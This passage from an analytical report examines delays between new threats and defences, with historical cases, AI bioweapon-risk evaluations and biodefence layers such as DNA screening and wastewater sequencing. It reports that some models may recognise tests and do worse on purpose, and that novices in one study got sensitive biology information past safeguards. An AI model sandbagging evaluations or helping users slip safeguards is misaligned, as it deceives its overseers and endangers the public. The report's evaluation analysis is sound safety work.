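That leaves about one chance in three that at least one warhead gets through, after the defenders have used 40 of their 44 interceptors. The odds would probably be worse in real conditions, since decoys can draw interceptors away and a design fault can make several fail together. But the Pentagon's testing office concluded in 2024 that the complete system had shown it could defend the country against a few missiles with simple countermeasures.

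An interception rate that is good enough against conventional missiles could be disastrous against nuclear ones. When Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, Israeli and American defences stopped perhaps 60% to 80% of those that did not fail on their own. The rest did little damage, partly because they were aimed at air bases, which are hard to destroy. If one of them had carried a nuclear warhead and been aimed at a city, it could have killed hundreds of thousands of people. A nuclear defence therefore needs to stop close to 100% of warheads, which is the main reason this row of the table has no closing date.

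Opponents also respond to missile defence. Russia has announced several new weapons designed to get past American defences, and China appears to be building hundreds of new missile silos. The American Physical Society points out that a missile defence starts to affect the arms race immediately but protects decisively only once it is nearly perfect.

The current plan, Golden Dome, is much more ambitious than the existing system. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in 2026 that a system of the kind President Trump ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Even that system "would be overwhelmed by a full-scale attack" from a major power, according to the estimate, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Lamb and Grego (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially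 Infeasible*, but it is not independent of the American Physical Society's study, which both helped lead. They note that some experts would prefer a smaller system against a limited strike, such as an attack by North Korea or an accidental launch. That goal is more achievable, but such a system would not protect against the attack that could do the most damage.

### Protections that people had not received

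Smallpox had been killing people for thousands of years when Edward Jenner tested a vaccine against it in 1796. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, 184 years later. Many rich countries had stopped its spread decades before that, so the gap depended heavily on where a person lived. The final stage took only ten years, from the start of the organisation's intensified campaign in 1967 to the last natural infection in 1977. For most of the 184 years, people lacked a way to produce the vaccine in quantity, keep it usable on long journeys and get it to everyone who needed it. Health workers also didn't have to deal with anyone redesigning smallpox to defeat the vaccine, whereas missile defence engineers face opponents who can redesign their weapons.

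The countermeasure came before the harm for both computer worms, Slammer and WannaCry. Microsoft issued a patch for the flaw behind Slammer in July 2002, six months before the worm appeared. Slammer reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes, so there was no time to install the patch once the worm began to spread. It also infected some of Microsoft's own computers. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft issued the patch that would have stopped WannaCry. The worm struck 59 days later, hitting more than 200,000 computers and disrupting hospitals across England.

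WannaCry also shows how a capability spreads. It relied on a tool developed by the US National Security Agency. Unknown people had stolen the tool and published it in April 2017. The United States had been able to exploit the flaw for years, but other attackers needed only about four weeks after publication to cause a worldwide outbreak.

In the notation of the protection gap, a patch existed six months before T_H(a) for Slammer and two months before it for WannaCry, but this made little difference to the victims. An early patch can also increase the danger to people who do not install it, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. The cases support the simple model of finding and fixing, in which the share of flaws that defenders fix matters more than the share they find.

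### Treaties and threats in place of a defence

When governments had no technical defence against a weapon, they often tried to prevent its use by agreement or by threat. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, but this did not prevent the gas warfare of 1915. They tried again after the war with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and the main armies in Europe did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation probably had at least as much to do with this as the protocol did.

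Efforts to ban bombers in the early 1930s failed because negotiators could not find a rule that would stop an aggressor from dropping bombs from aircraft not classed as bombers. They also rejected a ban on all military aircraft, because countries could use civil aircraft for military purposes and nobody could abolish or effectively control civil aircraft. People raise a similar problem in arguments about AI.

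Britain then tried deterrence. In 1934 it announced a larger air force, partly hoping to persuade Germany to give up its own expansion, but Germany continued. The plan had few reserves behind it, and *Disarmament and Rearmament* says the government "seemed to have frightened no one but themselves". British leaders also put off rearming while talks on an agreement continued.

For nuclear weapons, deterrence has lasted much longer. The United States still relies on it against Russia and China and does not expect to be able to shoot down a large attack from either. From 1972 to 2002, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed Washington and Moscow only limited defences, on the theory that if one side built extensive defences, the other would build more missiles. The two governments in effect agreed to leave the protection gap open because they thought trying to close it would be more dangerous.

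### Does the balance ever change?

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that these episodes matter less than they seem to. He says people regularly predict that a new technology will upset the balance between attack and defence, but there is little historical evidence of large changes in that balance.

Tabarrok's main evidence is a graph of deaths in war per head of population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies a great deal from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. He also points out that the cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, so a lone criminal now has more computing power than a large company once did, yet attackers have not overrun the internet. The US military's spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, almost a fivefold rise. Tabarrok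 considers this roughly what one would expect from economic growth and the rising share of the economy that is online. The cost of reading a human genome has also fallen, by six orders of magnitude, with no visible increase in biological attacks.

Tabarrok's explanation, which he calls underdeveloped, is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker must protect their own computers. If everybody needs both abilities, a technology that improves one more than the other may not shift power much. He expects AI to change the world more in the way the Industrial Revolution did than by enabling small groups to destroy countries, and he thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who predicts otherwise.

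This argument helps correct forecasts that rest on intuition alone. In the early 1930s many people in Britain were sure that no defence against the bomber was possible, and within a few years they were wrong. But there are several good replies to the argument, which together weaken it considerably.

The war graph has a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold rise looks modest. Deaths on it range from roughly 1 to 100 per 100,000 people a year, and a flat trend across that range can include terrible swings. For example, a century with 10 deaths per 100,000 every year has the same average as a century with none for 99 years and 1,000 per 100,000 in the remaining year, and neither need show a trend. That one year would kill 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people today.

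Six hundred years is also a short record for very rare events. If a catastrophe has a constant yearly probability, 600 years without one rule out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 0.5% a year. A risk of 0.5% a year still amounts to 39% over a century. The record for nuclear weapons is even shorter, and the 81 years since 1945 without another nuclear attack rule out only yearly probabilities above about 3.6%. The longest records have a further problem, because nobody would be around to compile them if civilisation had ended along the way.

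War deaths may not measure the offence-defence balance. The First World War is famous for its strong defensive positions, yet it was one of the deadliest periods on the graph. Death tolls probably depend more on how long governments are willing to fight. Nations have tended to give up once losses reach a certain level, whereas an epidemic would not stop for that reason.

Another reply is that people adapt what they build to the threat. They put shops and banks on the internet because encryption made it reasonably safe. In the Second World War, teams of codebreakers could read an enemy's messages, whereas today anyone can download free software whose encryption probably no government can break. This enormous shift towards defence hardly shows in the share of online business that criminals destroy. Had encryption stayed weak, people would have put less online, and the share lost might have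 looked much the same. Losses can therefore stay steady even when the balance between attack and defence changes greatly in either direction. Spending on security as a share of all computing costs would be a better measure, though it would also miss the businesses that people never started because of the risk.

The genome figures have a different weakness, because most of the fall in sequencing costs came before attackers could afford the price and could not have affected the number of attacks. A drop from a thousand times what an attacker can afford to a hundred times still leaves the price out of reach. Only the few years since the price became affordable count as evidence. Tabarrok accepts that such a price threshold could lie ahead, but says the claim needs a lot of evidence.

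His explanation also fits invading armies, which have to defend what they hold, much better than it fits a terrorist who expects to die and has almost nothing to defend.

Even if Tabarrok is right about the long run, his argument largely fails to address the protection gap, because many people can die before the balance returns to where it started. Gas caused nearly half a million casualties in a few years while armies developed masks and then had to deal with a new gas, but this doesn't show up on a graph of six centuries.

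### What six cases can show

Six cases are too few to estimate how long a typical gap lasts, and they are not a random sample. Choosing well-known cases makes defence look slower than it usually is, because worms that fail because most people have installed a patch rarely become famous. Slammer and WannaCry became famous because so many people had not installed one. But the record also leaves out any catastrophe that no historian would have survived, which makes the world look safer than it is. There is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

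Hindsight affects the dates too. A version of this table drawn up in 1934, nineteen years after the first deadly raids, would have listed "none" for a working defence against modern bombers, and that entry would have been out of date within a year. The same entry for missile defence in 2026 could also turn out to be temporary, but there is less reason for optimism because engineers have already had nearly seventy years and hundreds of billions of dollars, and they have to meet a far higher standard than radar did.

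The table's largest limitation is that it contains almost no evidence about small groups, whose access to dangerous capabilities is one of the main worries about AI. Governments were behind the gas, the bombers and the nuclear weapons, and the United States and Britain blame North Korea for WannaCry. Smallpox had no attacker, and nobody has identified who wrote Slammer. Small groups may take longer than states to build a weapon, which would give defenders more time. But they are also harder to find and threaten, so deterrence, which states have relied on in the absence of a defence against nuclear missiles, would probably work less well against them.

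## How close is AI to enabling a biological catastrophe?

In biology, AI developers test whether their models could help small groups cause mass harm. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both treated their best models as able to give people with little training real help towards making a known biological weapon. Neither company judged that its models could replace the experts needed to create a new weapon. Most of the evidence for these judgements comes from computer-based tests. The largest public laboratory trial found at most a modest benefit for novices, but it used models from mid-2025, and researchers disagree about what the result implies for newer ones.

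### What the thresholds mean

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, or greatly speed up their work.

OpenAI divides the risk in a similar way. Its *ChatGPT agent* describes the High level as covering models that could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework set the Critical level at a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human involvement.

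| Developer | Lower level | Higher level | Newest models, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with basic training towards known weapons | CB-2: replacing or greatly speeding up the experts needed for new weapons | Below CB-2 |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for a novice towards severe harm | Critical: help for an expert towards a dangerous new threat, or the whole process without people | High, below Critical |

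CB-1 and High relate to the date in the protection gap formula when small, inexperienced groups gain a harmful capability. CB-2 and Critical relate mainly to what skilled people could do and how severe the result might be, since people may have no immunity to a new disease and no treatment for it.

A model can reach the lower level without enabling a novice to cause a catastrophe. "Significant help" may not be enough for the novice to succeed, and many known weapons would harm far fewer people than a pandemic. OpenAI also treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other software, as High in 2025 without definitive evidence that it met the definition.

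Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September to have CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 notes some uncertainty about that judgement. Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same judgement in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, so "not CB-2" may not mean exactly the same thing in September as it did in June.

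### Tests of the newest models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

To test whether the model could replace experts, Anthropic had teams of specialists use it on difficult research problems and asked graders to score their reports. One scenario involved viruses that infect only bacteria, and another rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Thirteen of 16 participants in the virus scenario and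 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

If those estimates are right, the model cut about three weeks of expert work to two days, though people may have overestimated the time saved. But no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was good at reviewing literature and at computation but often misjudged which technical details mattered and how new an idea was. Producing a plan seven times as fast doesn't make it more feasible, and a team still needs someone with the expertise to recognize a poor one. This supports the decision to keep the model below CB-2.

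Mowshowitz, a commentator who regularly reviews these documents, agrees with the decision but asks what score would have changed it. Anthropic reports that the scores rise a little with each model, then decides whether they have risen enough to cross the threshold. He doubts that this method will catch a sudden improvement before it happens. Without a score fixed in advance, outsiders can't easily tell how close a model came to the threshold.

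*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous model posted on LessWrong, objects that the risk judgement rests on the work of few experts. It urges Anthropic to run more tests with human participants, develop new CB-2 tests with other organisations and have outsiders assess the risk independently. The newest automated CB-2 test known to the reviewers dated from May 2026, several models earlier. A small exercise can reveal a serious weakness in a model, but it is poor evidence that every skilled user would run into that weakness.

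OpenAI's latest results are similar. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) lists separate biology tests for the High and Critical levels. OpenAI placed both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at High. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that scores fell slightly on the High-level tests and rose slightly overall on the Critical-level tests. He doubts that the models belong at Critical but is not certain, partly because they may recognise a test and do worse on purpose. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

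OpenAI also tried a new exercise, reproduced in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). Two leading experts in pandemic science tried to elicit dangerous ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. But OpenAI had told them to use short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker with no specialist knowledge might. The result is reassuring about novices looking for ideas, but it is much weaker evidence about an expert who already has one.

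In another new test, a research company had GPT-6.2 Astra attempt, without human guidance, several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. The test covers the kind of ability described in the second half of the Critical definition. OpenAI said it did not yet have a threshold for a concerning result, so even a very good score would not have automatically triggered any action.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives independent test results for the model. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, had access to it for less than three weeks before delivering its final report. With some safeguards off, the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about practical laboratory problems, while specialists with doctorates scored 21.6%. SecureBio found no distinct jump in ability. The model scored about three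 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but did worse than earlier models on two other biology tests.

The model is clearly better than the experts, but the scoring exaggerates the gap between its 61% and their 21.6%. Each question offers several statements, and an answer counts only if every statement is judged correctly. Suppose each question has five statements and mistakes are independent. An expert who judges 74% of statements correctly would then get about 22% of questions right, and a model that judges 91% correctly would get about 62%.

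SecureBio also tested whether the model could rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. A version without safeguards scored between 78% and 107% across the tasks, sometimes beating the published results. If that ability spreads, withholding a risky tool while publishing a description of it will offer less protection.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) directly measured what people can do with a model, which the model's own score does not show. The researchers gave biology novices eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Ten participants had backgrounds such as English or philosophy and alternated between working with AI and with the internet alone. Another 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each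 worked under only one of the two conditions.

Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the tests also had scores from experts who had used the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

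The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were failing to get the best answers from the models or were overruling correct ones. This makes future uplift hard to project from the measured figure, because people may learn to use the models better, which would raise uplift even if the models stayed the same.

Participants in the study knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. A few found some of the questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data early for one test. But the researchers also gave participants in one set of tasks a useful scientific paper at the start, which probably reduced the advantage of having AI. These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. The larger question is whether an advantage on written problems carries over to physical work.

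### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the most direct test of that question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

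The researchers assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers divided them into groups. Participants then used harmless stand-ins to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and as many attempts as they wanted, but no instructions beyond the goal of each task and no help from other people. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

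The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). That difference is far too small to be statistically significant, and no individual task showed a significant difference in the full group either. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though. On one of those four, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group.

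So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had well under a 50% chance of producing a statistically significant result. After the trial, the researchers therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made people somewhat less successful or more than doubled their success. They estimated the probability of some improvement at about 86%.

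For the whole core process, the same model estimated a 1.32-fold improvement, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The success rate with the internet alone was 6.6%, so this implies a completion rate of about 9%, plausibly between 5% and 16%.

AI appears to have helped more when partial progress is counted. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI got that far. On the task where the groups differed most, people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. This could matter a great deal outside the trial, because the trial stopped after eight weeks and an attacker might continue for longer. People who were further along at the deadline would have a better chance of finishing later, although the trial can't show how many would have done so.

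Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Wrong advice

Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold improvement on computer-based tasks, while Active Site found perhaps a 1.4-fold improvement in the laboratory. The trials measured different things, but they used models of about the same age, so better models cannot explain the difference. One explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from text. If so, a lack of written information, which AI can supply, was never the most important barrier.

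*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers a different explanation. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American policy research organisation, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to study a planning decision in one of the tasks. Participants had to choose a suitable method and the right components from a supplied list. A computer could work out the correct answer from the data they had.

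Rodriguez and colleagues recounted how many people in the AI group had chosen correctly, based on what each person used in their last attempt. The original analysis had counted 56, but many of them had asked for several components, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 of the 56 completed the task, the original count had made practical skill seem to be the obstacle.

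| Stage reached in the AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Began the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right components | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

In the original count, 12 of the 56 people with a correct plan succeeded (21%), compared with 12 of 29 (41%) in the new count. Models had often given participants wrong advice about this decision, so some of what looked like a lack of manual skill was poor planning.

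If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, since people who spotted the right plan despite bad advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory. It also covers only one task, and finishing the core process required success at two others.

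Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This inference is reasonable, but it is a prediction about people based on tests of models, and the 2025 forecasts went wrong at that step. The trial's result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

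### Is hands-on skill a barrier?

SecureBio argues that tacit knowledge is a weak barrier to misuse. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that written instructions alone are unlikely to turn a novice into an expert, but think a novice who can keep asking for feedback may become skilled enough to be dangerous.

The trial lends this some support. Over a summer, nine of the 153 participants (6%) completed the core process in at most 156 hours of work without being taught how, and five of the nine did it without AI. The barrier is therefore not very high, and a determined group could work for much longer or choose its members for their ability.

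There is also evidence on the other side. Of the 29 people in the AI group who had a workable plan for the reanalysed task, 17 still failed. YouTube's popularity among participants suggests that they wanted to see someone do the work. The organisers also supplied a legal, well-equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

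Some scholars doubt that new science drives weapons programmes at all. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied past programmes and argued that expertise depends heavily on how people work together. Secrecy, poor management and the loss of experienced staff held back even programmes that had money and trained scientists. If that is right, a model that answers technical questions well removes only one of an attacker's problems. SecureBio could reply that an AI system is always available and can do some of what an experienced colleague used to do, without the risk of resignation or the need to trust another person with the secret.

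The two positions are easier to compare with numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a group has a 40% chance of planning correctly, a 40% chance of doing the laboratory work and a 5% chance of getting through everything else, including organisation and secrecy. Its overall chance is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.8%

If AI made planning certain to succeed, the group's overall chance of success would rise to 2%. The group would still almost certainly fail, as the scholars say, but the risk would be 2.5 times what it was, which would matter if the harm were large enough or enough groups tried. A model that also helped with the laboratory work could raise the chance to at most 5%. So the disagreement is partly about whether AI can affect the third figure, which neither virology questions nor the Active Site trial measures.

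There is little evidence from actual use. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 includes five cases of concerning research, enough to show that the problem is more than hypothetical but too few to establish how common it is. A developer sees only what happens on its own service and recognises only some of that. Legitimate research on dangerous diseases can also look alarming from outside.

In August 2026, RAND judged that AI had not crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. That judgment predates Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but the published results for both are consistent with it. They show gradual improvement, with each model still below its developer's higher level. However, both companies already act as though their models have reached the lower levels.

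## How ready are the protections against a biological attack?

An attacker who tried to use AI to make and release a pathogen would first face safeguards on the model, then checks on orders for synthetic DNA. After a release, defenders would rely on early detection, then masks and clean air, and finally vaccines and drugs. As of December 2026, all of these protections exist in some form, but none covers everyone it needs to. The firmest date for wider coverage is October 2027, when a US rule on DNA orders takes full effect, but that rule applies only to people who receive federal research money.

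| Protection | Coverage in December 2026 | What would widen it | Must defenders know the pathogen first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on models | Leading developers' own services | An answer to open-weight models | Partly |
| DNA order screening | Voluntary for most buyers | US rule for federally funded buyers, October 2027 | Mostly |
| Early detection | Samples from some travellers and aircraft | Sequencing on a far larger scale | No, if laboratories sequence everything in a sample |
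| Masks and clean air | Mainly hospitals | Stockpiles and equipment for essential workers | No |
| Vaccines and drugs | Products for some known diseases | Faster trials, production and delivery | Usually |

The last column matters for timing because governments can install a protection that works against any pathogen before anyone attacks. T_P can therefore come before T_H even if nobody predicts the weapon. This isn't possible with a vaccine matched to a new pathogen, because developers can't make it until the pathogen appears.

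### Safeguards on models

Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, because its tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a weapon. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check requests and answers, and when one flags something, a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, takes over (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

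At first the classifiers also flagged ordinary questions about symptoms or laboratory results. In August Anthropic retrained them on more detailed rules, which in its tests cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology or molecular design still triggered the switch, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development. This also hinders defensive work, because scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and their questions can look like an attacker's.

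The 85% figure measures how much less the safeguards inconvenience honest users. The share of harmful requests that get through matters more for the protection gap, and it is harder to establish. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, which used earlier models, most novices had little trouble getting sensitive information.

Developers can change model safeguards faster than any other layer of protection, and Anthropic's retrained classifiers followed the launch by two months. Covering every model is harder. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US policy panel at the Atlantic Council, notes that even strong safeguards leave open models uncovered. If the six-month lag that CEPS reported holds for biology, safeguards on the best models delay small groups by about that long. The commission also noted in July that the United States had no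 mandatory federal framework for testing models' biological risks before release.

### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies, and some make it themselves on benchtop machines. Suppliers that screen orders use software to look for sequences from dangerous organisms or toxins, and also check who the customer is.

Concern about the trade in synthetic DNA goes back at least to 2002, when scientists made a virus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private groups had written screening software by the mid-2000s, but companies used it voluntarily. The Washington Times reported in October 2025 that a Microsoft team had found that AI-redesigned proteins escaped much commercial screening, and that the team had then helped to update the software.

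On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy, 15 months after the deadline in its own executive order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

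The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so most of it is not yet in full force. It does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. As of December 2026, US law therefore does not require every supplier to screen every customer, and a supplier with only private customers has little commercial reason to pay for screening.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes some experts who see other limits. New benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, but Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rule leaves out machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy those back but does not require it. Drew Endy of Stanford University sees the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but is unsure that NIST will get the money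 to do so much work so quickly.

Congress could extend the requirement to everyone. In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, asked for such a law in the open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Two bipartisan bills are pending. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge and pass them early in the session that begins in January 2027, with binding rules to follow within a year. Even on that optimistic schedule, rules for the whole US market might not exist until early 2028, about 25 years after the 2002 warning.

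Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening efforts. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards anyway to keep selling to American customers. This could spread screening faster than a treaty would, though it gives no protection against suppliers that don't need the US market.

Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, has set the most specific targets. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) want more than 80% of DNA and benchtop-machine companies to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies only to companies that screen, barely meeting both targets would mean that about 72% of suppliers screen effectively. The share of orders screened effectively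 could be higher, because large companies handle more orders. They also want enough secrecy that a would-be attacker can't easily tell which suppliers have weak screening.

Monrad and colleagues no longer think screening longer sequences is enough on its own, given recent technical advances. They are working on better software and on controls at other points in the supply chain, and say they would give screening lower priority if it became much less effective.

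### Early detection

A new disease is often discovered only when doctors notice unusual cases. Genetic sequencing can reveal it sooner. Laboratories can test a sample for particular pathogens, or sequence all the genetic material in it and look for anything that is spreading. The second approach, called pathogen-agnostic, can in principle find a pathogen nobody has seen before.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already runs a programme that samples international air travellers who volunteer. The commentator aghuff reports in *The Defender's Advantage* that the programme passed one million participants in January 2026 and has analysed more than 2,600 samples of aircraft waste water. It published the first two sequences of a new variety of influenza seven days before anyone else. Influenza is a familiar disease, so this is weaker evidence about how quickly the programme would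 find an engineered disease.

Detecting an outbreak a week earlier can prevent many infections. If infections double every week and a vaccine arrives a fixed time after detection, a week's extra warning halves the number of people infected by the time the vaccine arrives, and three weeks' warning cuts it to an eighth.

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a 2025 RAND study by Patel, Milton and colleagues, estimates what it would take to detect a pathogen that infects much of the population before anyone looks ill. Its example system sequences waste water from aircraft at ten major international airports and nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. Each day it produces 145 billion short reads, or fragments of genetic code, from the waste water and 16 million longer ones from the swabs. It needs so many waste-water reads because almost all the genetic material in waste water comes from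 sources other than the pathogen. If one waste-water read in ten billion came from the new pathogen, the system would pick up about 14 a day, while a system a thousand times smaller would pick up about one every ten weeks.

The existing traveller programme is far smaller than the system Patel and colleagues describe. Since 2021 it has had a million participants, or roughly 600 a day, and collected 2,600 waste-water samples, or fewer than two a day. Expanding it requires steady funding but no scientific breakthrough, and aghuff found conflicting accounts of whether US funding for waste-water monitoring was secure beyond autumn 2026. No government appears to have set a date for a system of the size Patel and colleagues describe.

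Detection also has to lead to action. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls US biosecurity governance "structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats". During the outbreaks of 2025, detection was repeatedly late and coordination poor, which gives some support for extending that view beyond the United States.

### Masks, clean air and germicidal light

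Physical protections reduce how much of any pathogen people breathe in. Patel and colleagues propose using them to keep a country running until vaccines or drugs are ready. For a fast-spreading lethal disease, they recommend stockpiling reusable rubber respirators for essential workers that filter both inhaled and exhaled air. They also recommend equipment that cleans the air in essential workplaces at a rate equivalent to 2.5 air changes an hour.

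In a well-mixed room, the steady level of an airborne pathogen is inversely proportional to the rate at which ventilation and cleaning remove it. If ordinary ventilation changes the air once an hour, adding the equivalent of 2.5 more changes an hour cuts the level to about 29% of what it was (1/3.5).

Masks and clean air can together shrink an outbreak even if neither is perfect. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect four others, people wear respirators for 70% of their risky contact, and respirators stop 90% of transmission when worn. Each case then leads to 4 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 1.5 others, and the outbreak keeps growing. If clean air also reduces half of the remaining exposure by 71%, each case leads to about 0.95 others, and the outbreak slowly shrinks. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that infections fall in proportion to exposure.

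Filters and ultraviolet light can both clean the air. *Breathing Clean Air* (2024) explains that germicidal ultraviolet stops microbes from reproducing by damaging their genetic material. In one common arrangement, shielded lamps treat the air near the ceiling and keep the light away from the people below. Health authorities have recognised the method as an additional protection against tuberculosis since 1994.

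The evidence that ultraviolet air cleaning prevents infections in ordinary buildings is weaker than the laboratory evidence. *Environmental Disinfection in Long-Term Care Facilities* (2026) describes a randomised trial in four Australian care homes that compared working ultraviolet units with inactive ones. The zones with working units had 0.36 fewer respiratory infections on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.09 fewer to 0.37 more. In 81 American nursing homes, weekly COVID-19 cases fell by 1.69 per 1,000 residents after managers installed ultraviolet air cleaning, but this change was not statistically significant either. These results are compatible with either a useful benefit or no benefit. Care home residents also catch infections in ways that cleaner air can't prevent, such as close contact with staff.

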